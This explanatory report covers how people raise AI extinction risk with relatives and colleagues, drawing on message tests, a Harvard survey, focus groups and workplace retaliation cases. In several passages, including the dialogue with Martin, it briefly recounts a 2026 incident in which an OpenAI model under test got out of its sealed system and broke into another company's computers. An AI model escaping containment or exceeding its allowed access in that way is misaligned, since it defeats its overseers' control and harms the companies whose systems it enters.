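The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw each message three or four times, for a total of about 3,500 views per message. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst. The method avoids the problem of people rating everything highly, but it can't show how many people would have signed a petition, which is much harder than picking a message.

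Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Trump voters and the oldest participants responded most strongly to messages about weapons.

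A refusal to think about mass death can't by itself explain the low score for existential risk, given the result for weapons of mass destruction, which can also kill enormous numbers of people. People may find it easier to picture a person using a weapon than an AI acting on its own, which would fit the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI.

Three messages are a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's result. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," pulled the mental health theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. A better set of extinction messages might also have scored higher, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the way a message presented it.

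The winning theme also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, so a father who agrees that AI threatens his son's job may tell him to learn a trade such as plumbing.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard summarizing the argument of his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

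About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. The survey's main question was the AI Impacts question with two changes. People had to assume that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded, and they chose one of seven ranges instead of giving a number.

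In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range after an hour of argument. The paper reports this as a rise from 50% to 70% because it counts each answer as the midpoint of its range. That makes the change sound larger than it was, since the median is just the 45th of the 89 answers in order of size, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 54 people gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

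| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers moved most, which is encouraging for anyone whose relatives have never thought about the subject. However, 60% of the newcomers is only nine people, and the apparent reversal among experts comes from two. Participants also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when those who had just learned a lot might have remembered knowing less than they did.

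The study had no control group. If a similar audience had answered the questions twice without hearing the talk, or had heard a lecture on another subject in between, the difference between the groups would show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given a higher number the second time because they had spent an hour in a room full of worried people, or because they felt obliged to the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that kind of social pressure. They were also the questioner and the speaker at the event they were evaluating.

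### How both results can be true

| | Message test | Harvard event |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | Short messages, four at a time | About an hour of talk, objections and questions |
| Who took part | 1,063 Americans from online panels | 89 people who chose to attend and answered twice |
| What they judged | Which messages would move them to act | How likely catastrophe was |
| What the researchers compared | Existential risk with five other themes | Each person's answers before and after |

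A message that ranks last can still change what people believe. The Harvard audience never spent an hour hearing about jobs or children, and doing so might have led more of them to write to a representative.

The length of the message probably matters less than it seems to. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines were enough to shift people's ratings. In a pilot study, Wilson had 100 Americans, including 20 of his friends and relatives, read one of four slightly longer explanations of catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said they were much more concerned. This is weak evidence because he asked people to judge their own change in concern and had no control group.

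Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned people before and after they read. One group of 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, the group had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to extinction risk. A frightening account may therefore make a listener gloomier about AI in general without convincing them of the particular danger the speaker had in mind.

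The difference between belief and action matters more than length. The Harvard survey's question closest to action was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% already agreed, which left little room for an increase, and afterwards 96% did. The Harvard result, for all its faults, is more relevant to a woman who wants her father to understand why she is frightened. If she wants him to sign a petition, the message test suggests that she should talk about his grandchildren.

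### Familiar harms first, then a real case

Neither study tested the order that the conversation guides recommend, which starts with problems people already know about and moves on to extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing it. The research firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

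The scripts began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then covered catastrophic risk, including the possibility of AI threatening humans by itself, and ended with proposals for regulation. The July script supported the section on catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. After more details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

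This is somewhat encouraging for gradualists, but starting with familiar harms was not enough, because listeners also needed a real event that resembled the danger. Soares could point out that the script eventually reached AI threatening humanity, and that participants took that threat seriously once they had a reason to.

The evidence is qualitative. Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed other things between the two rounds. For example, the August script admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The first group to hear a shocking story will also react more strongly than a relative who has seen it on the news for two months.

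In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. That fits the broad support for safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll.

### Choice of words

Most of the evidence on wording comes from AI studies, and it suggests that speakers can worry less about vocabulary. The main experiment by Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI as though it were human changes people's views of it. The 718 participants read about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. One version of a text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The two versions had much the same effect on participants' views, including whether humans might lose control of AI.

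These explanations were neutral, and people read them only once. A human-like word could cause more trouble in an argument about extinction, because a sceptic may challenge it. Some of Wilson's friends and family asked him why a machine without desires would ever turn on anyone. He often succeeded by explaining that a system can follow its instructions too literally, or can seek resources because they help with almost any goal. His experience is anecdotal, but it is a good reason to have an explanation ready before saying that an AI "wants" something.

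Some evidence about labels comes from outside AI. In *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, Rethink Priorities tested public reactions to several terms that effective altruists use. People liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" relatively well and consistently liked "longtermism", the view that the far future deserves much more moral attention, less. The two terms name different ideas, so the result doesn't show that renaming an unpopular idea would make people like it more.

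A message can also fail because it insults the listener. Engagious found that "AI is making people dumber" didn't persuade people who used AI, because they didn't think it was making them dumber. Saying that AI was dehumanizing worked much better. If a nephew tells his aunt that chatbots rot the brain when she uses one to plan her holiday, she will probably stop listening before he brings up extinction.

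Mentioning films may do less harm than gradualists fear. The August script included an admission that the risk resembles Hollywood films. Participants then brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but not to dismiss the risk. Engagious thinks these stories gave them something familiar to compare it with. A relative who asks "like *The Terminator*?" may therefore be trying to follow the argument.

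### Stated probabilities

The case for choosing a number carefully comes mainly from research on other risks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about how AI developers should present evidence that a system is safe, draws on a general lesson from behavioural economics that a danger with a 10% chance of happening can seem more likely than one with a 90% chance of not happening, though the two are the same. It recommends giving the 10% figure, because the 90% figure may encourage people to take risks. For a speaker at home, giving both is fairer. "I think there's a one in ten chance, so we'll probably be fine, and that's still much too high" is harder to misunderstand than either half alone.

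People also disagree about what the words used to describe probabilities mean. The lowest answer on the Harvard survey was "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares labelled "very unlikely or impossible". A sister who thinks extinction is impossible and a brother who gives it a 4% chance would have ticked the same box, though he might want governments to act and she would see no reason to. If a relative calls the risk very unlikely, it helps to ask whether he means a one-in-thirty chance or no chance at all.

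Speakers can make an estimate sound firmer than it is. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, Mike tells sceptical readers that Amodei puts the chance of AI threatening humanity at 10–25%, then averages this to about one in six. But the range was one man's guess, and taking its midpoint adds no information. Mike then does better by allowing that the true figure may be nearer 1% and asking whether the reader would put loved ones on a plane with a 1% chance of blowing up.

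The comparison works because it doesn't depend on the number being right. One weakness, which a quick listener may spot, is that a family can decline to board a plane, but nobody has offered them that choice about AI. Mike posted the essay to ask for feedback and gives no evidence of how readers responded.

### Who is speaking

Studies of talking about AI risk give mixed results on citing experts, the obvious way for an ordinary person to borrow authority. Wilson found that it worked on some of his friends and relatives but less well on others. One of the four texts in his pilot relied on experts' concerns, and the other three explained how AI might become dangerous. A story about gradually losing control had the largest average effect, but with only 25 readers per text, the differences could easily have been due to chance.

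It matters which experts a speaker cites. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) showed Americans a statement in which Musk called AI a fundamental existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning made an impression on many respondents, but most didn't trust him to manage the risk. The poll was in the spring, before the July focus groups in which conservatives were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei.

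The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. But the three statements made different claims. The Pope said that AI should serve the human good, Hawley called it a threat, and Andreessen said it might be one of the best things people had ever made. Respondents may have been reacting to the claims and not the speakers, so the result doesn't show that a Catholic grandmother would find a statement more convincing because it came from the Pope. To test the speaker's effect, researchers would have to attribute the same sentence to different people.

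A speaker's technical job may not be a strong reason to trust their view of the risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. So a cousin's work on AI doesn't show that he has looked into extinction. But learning about safety may not be what makes researchers worry, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about it. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard more about the subject did not start out with higher estimates.

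The evidence on how the speaker's closeness to the listener affects the response comes from elections and anecdotes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s which found that voters were influenced mainly by talking in person to opinion leaders in their own communities, and later work in several countries found much the same. That favours relatives over strangers, but an opinion leader is someone whose views others already seek, and whom people ask can depend on the topic. A family may ask one aunt about money and another about doctors, but if they consult neither about technology, neither is an opinion leader on AI for them.

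Closeness also makes it harder to tell what a listener thinks, because friends and family have more reason to spare the speaker's feelings than strangers in an anonymous survey do. Wilson thanked his friends and family for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, whether they found it interesting or were "just too polite to tell me to stop".

### One listener or several, invited or uninvited

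The studies took place in different settings, but none compared how people respond to the same message alone and in a group. In the message test, people answered alone online. At Harvard, participants listened together and answered anonymously. Engagious separated its focus groups by politics and sex, so a conservative man heard the script among other conservative men. A family dinner may instead mix men and women with different politics who have argued about other things before.

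Research on other subjects is therefore still the best guide to whether to talk to people alone or in a group. If a joke can silence several worried relatives at once, as in the example of Ruth's family, talking to one person at a time is safer. One advantage of a group is that a sceptical relative may raise an objection that a quieter one shares but wouldn't have mentioned. Kestin played the sceptic at Harvard, but he had prepared and had no old grudge against the speaker.

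Researchers have an even greater advantage over relatives, because their participants have agreed to listen. The Harvard audience went to an evening lecture about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. These results show how people respond once they have paid attention. A man whose son brings up extinction during the football hasn't agreed to listen and may not take in the argument.

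Evidence about uninvited conversations comes from accounts such as those of Häggström's friends, who were kind about his fears but didn't share them, and the forum contributor who waits for people to ask about his interests. Both fit the common-sense view that people listen more closely when they have asked a question. Many relatives never ask, so a speaker can instead ask for permission, with something like "Can I tell you what's been worrying me?", and accept a no.

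### An invented conversation

The following people and conversation are invented. Joanna is drying dishes with her father, Martin, a retired roofer who votes conservative and thinks technology companies are run by children. He complains that his granddaughter now asks a chatbot for help before asking her parents.

Joanna asks what bothers him about it. He says nobody checked whether it was safe before they sold it to kids. She says she has the same worry about the bigger systems, and asks if she can tell him about something that happened in July. He says she's going to anyway.

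She tells him that OpenAI was testing its AI in a sealed-off system when it got out and broke into another company's computers. Martin asks if anyone was hurt. "No," she says, "but they hadn't meant it to leave the test."

"So it's *The Terminator*," says Martin.

"With fewer motorbikes." She puts down the tea towel. "I think something like that could kill nearly everyone, Dad. There's maybe a one in ten chance of it in Ellie's lifetime, so probably not. But I think about it a lot."

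Martin says one in ten sounds like a number somebody made up. Joanna admits it's a guess, and that some people who know far more than she does say it's much lower and some say much higher. He reminds her that she was like this about the bees, and she says she was right about them. He says they ought to test these things properly before they let them out, and that he'd sign something if she had it. Then he asks whether Ellie should stop using the chatbot for her homework.

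Some of Joanna's choices have better support than others. The message test and the focus groups support starting with children, and the focus groups also support telling a conservative about a real incident instead of quoting executives. Her way of giving the odds is based on research about other risks. Talking to him alone and asking permission are based on anecdote and common sense.

If she had stopped when Martin agreed about testing, he might still have offered to sign something, but he wouldn't have known what she was afraid of. He hasn't changed his mind about extinction, but that isn't proof that she said it badly. At Harvard, most people gave the same answer after an hour with a professional advocate as they had before.

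## What speakers have lost among family, friends and colleagues

In the invented conversation, Martin brought up his daughter's old alarm about the bees but kept listening. By contrast, a content writer who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 felt unable to discuss AI with any of her friends or family, who found the idea ridiculous. She compared herself to the boy who cried wolf, because over the years they had seen her get worked up about a series of other worst-case scenarios.

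Her worry had begun when she tried ChatGPT and feared it would replace her at work. Her employer held a meeting to promise that people would keep leading the work "for now". She read up on the subject, came across Hinton and then Yudkowsky, and at first thought she had found a doomsday cult. She spent a month looking for a calm majority of experts and never found one. By the time she wrote the post, she was spending every free moment looking up predictions, which felt like getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors. She was also struggling to save money, look after her mental health or find a job she liked, because she thought everyone might be about to die.

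Speakers can suffer embarrassment, lose credibility, or damage their relationships or careers. Embarrassment may last only an evening, and a man whose friends tease him may suffer nothing else. A loss of credibility can last for years. A relationship suffers if the two people become less at ease together or see less of each other. Damage to a career means losing pay, a promotion or a job, and a woman whose manager stops giving her good projects may never find out why.

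The content writer had mainly lost credibility, much of it before she took AI extinction risk seriously. Her earlier alarms made this one easy to dismiss, which fits the idea of a credibility budget, though those alarms had nothing to do with AI. Her post doesn't mention a quarrel or a friend who stopped seeing her, but she couldn't turn to the people around her about what frightened her most.

Her friends and family haven't given their side. If they had seen her panic and recover before, they may have thought that taking the new fear seriously would make it worse. They could have been right about that even if they were wrong about AI.

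Strangers on the forum, where she had asked how people cope, were more willing to talk. One, who had a master's degree in machine learning, told her that it was valuable for a writer to describe how her understanding of the subject was changing, and that she should keep doing it. Others argued about supervolcanoes instead. One person said that a supervolcano could plausibly wipe out humanity too, another put the chance well below one in 10,000 this century, and the discussion moved on to what a probability means.

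### Jokes, strain and sympathy

The other first-hand accounts of private conversations describe milder strain. Häggström had at least one unpleasant exchange with friends, and a reader of the grantmaker's family letter admitted to ruining Greek Easter, but none of these people reports a divorce or an estrangement. Someone whose marriage ended partly over AI might prefer not to publish the story, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that such losses don't happen.

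Some speakers joke about the risk so that they lose less by raising it. David Africa wrote on LessWrong that he saw a good chance of everyone dying from AI within about five years. He admitted that he often joked about it in conversation, but he urged his friends and family to think seriously about how their lives would change. Joking lets a speaker back off if nobody laughs, but friends who have heard the jokes for a year may not realise that he means it.

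Listeners can also sympathize with the speaker without judging whether the claim is true. Around Thanksgiving 2026, an American father of grown-up children wrote that several essays by worried young people in the industry, including Africa's post, had haunted him. He had never been an activist, but he thought about flying to Britain for a PauseAI rally, for the sake of grandchildren he didn't yet have. A teacher who replied saw the same helplessness in students and blamed adults for raising them to feel fragile. Like the kindness that annoyed Häggström, the reply addressed young people's state of mind but not whether AI would kill them.

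The father was responding to strangers. He might have reacted differently to his own daughter, because a parent who hears this from a child also has to worry about the child.

AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, offers a course for colleagues, relatives and others close to a worried employee. It covers how to recognise a serious concern, why intelligent people talk themselves out of one, and where to report it. A husband who had taken the course could help if his wife came home frightened about a test result. Most speakers have only a general claim about the future, so their relatives can't help in that way.

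### AI researchers, asked in private

People who work on AI have also worried about how their colleagues would react. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, warned that researchers might not feel free to discuss extinction, which would make the field worse at preventing it. The report did not measure how common this was, so it is most useful as a record of what some insiders feared at the time.

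Two years later, in February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers about the future of AI, focusing on the risks from advanced systems. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates selected 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. They were a much more ordinary group than the famous guests on Fridman's podcast, although researchers who disliked the subject could have declined to take part.

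The researchers disagreed about whether the main arguments for the risk were sound, but many engaged with them. When Gates followed up five or six months later, about half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about one in seven had done something new at work because of it. The researchers preferred technical reading by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. One reader of the results said that people in AI safety often assume researchers haven't thought much about the subject, but the transcripts showed that many already knew the arguments. Soares's dinner guests had made a similar mistake about the elected official.

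An engineer who is nervous about raising the subject would benefit from knowing in advance which colleagues will take it well. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) looked for clues, such as demographic details, but the process was so messy that the full details were never published. That makes it a poor basis for choosing a colleague to confide in.

The interviews are better evidence of what specialists will discuss than of what they lose by raising the subject. Gates had no say in anyone's promotion, and the 83 researchers who agreed to share their transcripts did so anonymously. A researcher could be open with Gates and still avoid the subject with the head of their laboratory.

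### What changed inside the companies

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks from AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies.

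Many more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all employees of companies building the most advanced models. A day later the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

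The letter asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. People could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many of them do. Signing was also safer than speaking alone, because the signers shared the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, so his employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that at OpenAI, Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that companies might have to pace development. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what happens to an employee who objects alone.

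Coxon, 27, acted alone when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote in a thread that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the thread at length.

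Coxon's views were apparently familiar to his colleagues. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article that drew on a dozen employees at several companies, quotes one Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another thought it was good that Coxon had taken the chat public. AI workers were discussing the danger in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

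These employees were more guarded about their fear with outsiders than with one another. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, told the newspaper that people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they were scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme", and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Leahy campaigns for regulation and would like that to be true, but several employees spoke under their own names that week. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while still working at Anthropic, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". The article appeared within days of these statements, too early to show whether anyone suffered for them at work.

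The subject may even have brought some colleagues closer. An engineer who goes to a private dinner with people who share her fear has the company that the content writer lacked. She may also overestimate how many of her colleagues are worried, because those who aren't have little reason to come.

Coxon lost money by leaving Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* explains that he had been there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they can keep any of their shares. The loss is well documented, but he chose it, and nobody imposed it on him for speaking. It may also have made him easier to believe for people who suspect a sales pitch because, as he pointed out, he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

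Some strangers were still unimpressed. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes one who replied that Coxon had used the attention to offer "zero solutions". That was a little unfair, since he did suggest temporarily pausing improvements to models' capabilities. Many relatives would recognise the complaint, though, and a daughter with no plan for governing AI is more likely to hear it from her father than a researcher is from his colleagues.

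### Losing a job

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. This is the clearest case of people losing their jobs in a dispute connected with AI risk, but the researchers and OpenAI disagree about why they were fired.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account of being fired. The head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and he got no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

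OpenAI responded that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In a longer statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press.

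Outsiders can't settle why OpenAI fired the three researchers, because the company generally keeps employment matters private and the researchers have their own reputations to defend. The dispute is over their warnings about monitoring and what they shared with outside organisations. The three worked on safety, and even by their own account, OpenAI didn't fire them for telling a colleague that AI might kill everyone.

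Former colleagues are now afraid to speak, according to Korbak et al., and Wang warned those who remained that they could be next without ever learning why. An employee who believes her will keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is true.

An employer can also punish someone without firing them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) counts dismissal, demotion and a pattern of deliberately isolating a person who raised a concern as retaliation. It excludes honest feedback and performance management. An engineer whose team stops asking her to lunch could find it hard to tell whether they are punishing her for raising a concern or are just tired of hearing about superintelligence.

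Many more people seem to fear such losses than can show they have suffered one. Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, surveyed AI workers and found that 82% had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42% cited fear of blacklisting and 40% cited fear of losing shares. The 82% figure is weak evidence about silence on extinction risk, because the question covered any concern about safety, capability or accuracy, including an exaggerated claim about a product. It also measures only what people expected to happen, since those who stayed silent didn't find out whether anyone would have blacklisted them.

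A Google DeepMind researcher wrote online that an employee might lose their job for repeatedly going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things that made the company look bad. The researcher wasn't sure even of that, and thought that doing it once might bring only a warning. This is a guess by someone who was content with their employer, but if it is right, ordinary conversation at work falls far short of what would get someone fired.

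Employees are also safer speaking out when their company can't easily replace them. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that good AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable, so companies are already reluctant to fire dozens of them at once. Tom Smith's *A Lab Employee's Guide to Raising Concerns*, published on 17 November 2026, tells employees almost the opposite, that their laboratory's survival probably doesn't depend on their research because it has other researchers. Smith thinks their power comes from being able to speak out, and doubts that anyone else will speak out if they don't.

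Both can be right, because each person's risk falls as more employees speak. A company can spare one researcher, or three, much more easily than fifty. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin says companies are also scared that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys. That fear gives employees who object some protection as a group, though it didn't save Korbak's job.

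Most speakers don't work for AI companies. An accountant who tells her colleagues at lunch that AI may kill everyone has no rare AI skills to bargain with, but she isn't threatening her firm's business either. She is more likely to lose credibility than her job. If the partners decide she is excitable, they may give a difficult client to someone else, and she may never connect this with what she said. Such a loss is plausible but very hard to document, since even the partners might not know why they chose someone else.

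### Conversations that leave no record

People have less reason to write about a conversation that went well. If one of the content writer's friends had heard her out, she might never have turned to strangers.

Published stories can be badly misleading if people whose conversations went badly are more likely to write about them. Suppose a hundred people tell their families that they fear extinction from AI, and ten get a bad reception. If five of those ten write about it, and only two of the other ninety do, a reader who relies on the seven stories will conclude that about 70% of these conversations go badly, when the true figure is 10%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't tell from published stories how often speakers are harmed by speaking.

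Good receptions are also easy to overlook. If someone's sister answers "I worry about that too" and goes on peeling potatoes, she has responded well, but neither of them will think the exchange worth writing down. The approving messages in the Anthropic group chat became public only because someone told reporters about them.

Some of the worst experiences are probably missing as well. A confidentiality agreement can keep a former employee from speaking, and a woman whose family reads her posts can't easily complain about her family there. People who never raise the subject have no conversation to describe, though they may be as alone with it as the content writer was.

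## Whether public ridicule has declined since 2023

At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone would die unless AI development stopped. He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery, then said the government had a process for handling the risks and opportunities of AI.

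It is hard to say what they were laughing at. Doocy had followed a prediction of universal death with a very mild question, and that contrast can be funny whatever the subject. Still, a reporter would be unlikely to ask about an approaching hurricane in the same tone. A viewer who privately shared the worry would probably have concluded that serious people found it ridiculous.

A White House audience laughed at a warning about AI in 2023, but a similar warning got a different reception in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed him about what scared him. President Trump responded to the growing alarm by saying "it's going to be fine", which caused an outcry, according to the Los Angeles Times.

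The four readers' letters in the Los Angeles Times' *AI isn’t the only danger to humanity that companies should rein in* (2026) also took the warning seriously, and none made fun of people who fear extinction. One reader was almost hopeful, because she could not remember business leaders ever before risking market share for the good of humankind. Another thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone within a decade, but said it was already killing some people through pollution from data centres and chatbots that encourage suicide. A third compared the president's reassurance to the calm voice of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship. Editors choose which letters to print, so the published letters can't show how many readers sent mocking ones.

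The documentary maker Daniel Roher offers a better comparison, because he was talking about the same subject before and after the change. He released a film about the risks of AI in March 2026, to mixed reviews. In Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, he said he had expected it to have a bigger impact. In the week of Coxon's resignation, friends and family started calling him to ask how worried they should be. They went from indifference to interest, but Roher doesn't say that anyone had laughed at him in March.

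### How "doomer" became an insult

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s it described people who expected civilisation to collapse as oil ran out, and some of them called themselves doomers. In 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon character, a young man who has given up on life. Climate campaigners later used it to criticise people who thought it was too late to act.

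In each case the word "doomer" suggested despair, so it poorly describes many people who fear extinction from AI. Someone who campaigns for a pause in AI development believes that people can still prevent the catastrophe. A brother who calls his sister a doomer may be accusing her of giving up when she is asking him to do something.

Supporters of faster AI development did a lot to make "doomer" an insult in this debate. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible, called its opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, used "doomer" to allege a financial motive as well as a gloomy temperament. He wrote in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some professional AI safety experts are paid to be doomers, and that people should treat what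 they say accordingly.

In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser at the White House, used the insult in a post on X. He wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong because AI had not suddenly raced ahead of human control, a claim that can be checked. In 2023 the White House had only responded to a reporter's joke.

Some people don't choose a side. Roher, for example, called his film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. The title lets a nervous person take the subject seriously and also laugh about it, much as David Africa did with his friends.

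### What holiday guides told families to expect

AI extinction risk has become more prominent since 2023 in the guides to Thanksgiving arguments that American publications run every November. These guides give a rough picture of what editors think families will talk about.

The 2023 example is *How to talk to your family about AI over the holidays*, published just before the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Most of it explains the chatbot, the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and disputes over jobs and copyright. Its list of questions that relatives might ask also includes "Is this how we end up with Skynet?", a reference to the murderous computer system in *The Terminator*. The answer says that some people believe superintelligent AI will threaten humanity, and adds, "As crazy as that might sound, many leading AI researchers believe this is possible". It then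 moves on to harms "here and now".

Nate Soares would object to that wording because it tells readers that the idea sounds crazy before they can decide for themselves. The guide was still fair to the people who worry. In November 2023, many relatives knew so little about AI that the guide suggested asking ChatGPT to write a poem about the family pet.

Dotan and Weber (2025) wrote *Your Family & Friends Have Questions About Tech & AI* for people whose relatives would expect them to speak for the technology industry. Their introduction lists three sore subjects: the shaky finances of the AI boom, the environmental effects of data centres and the "secret worldviews" of the industry's elites. For each topic, they give half-joking advice that consists of a quick answer and then a way to change the subject. On whether AI is a bubble, they suggest quoting Sam Altman, or Dario Amodei if the family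 hates Trump.

*Pass the AI Slop*, a newsletter from the progressive media company Crooked Media, appears to date from the same Thanksgiving and was more hopeful. It joked about finding out what the nation's uncles think of AI and suggested that the whole family might support "reining in the robots".

In November 2026 the New York Times published a guide headlined "How to talk with your family about A.I. doom on Thanksgiving". The day before the holiday, the public radio network NPR aired *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table* (Roose and Newton, 2026), which discussed how families could have a "productive, fact-based conversation" about AI. The technology magazine Wired covered families who fight about AI.

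| Thanksgiving | Guide or article | Likely readers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *How to talk to your family about AI over the holidays* | People who follow AI | ChatGPT, Altman, jobs and copyright, with a short answer on extinction |
| 2025 | Dotan and Weber | Technology insiders | The financial bubble, power and water |
| Probably 2025 | Crooked Media | Progressives | Limits on AI |
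| 2026 | New York Times | General readers | "A.I. doom" |
| 2026 | Roose and Newton | NPR listeners | How to discuss AI |
| 2026 | Wired | General readers | Family arguments about AI |

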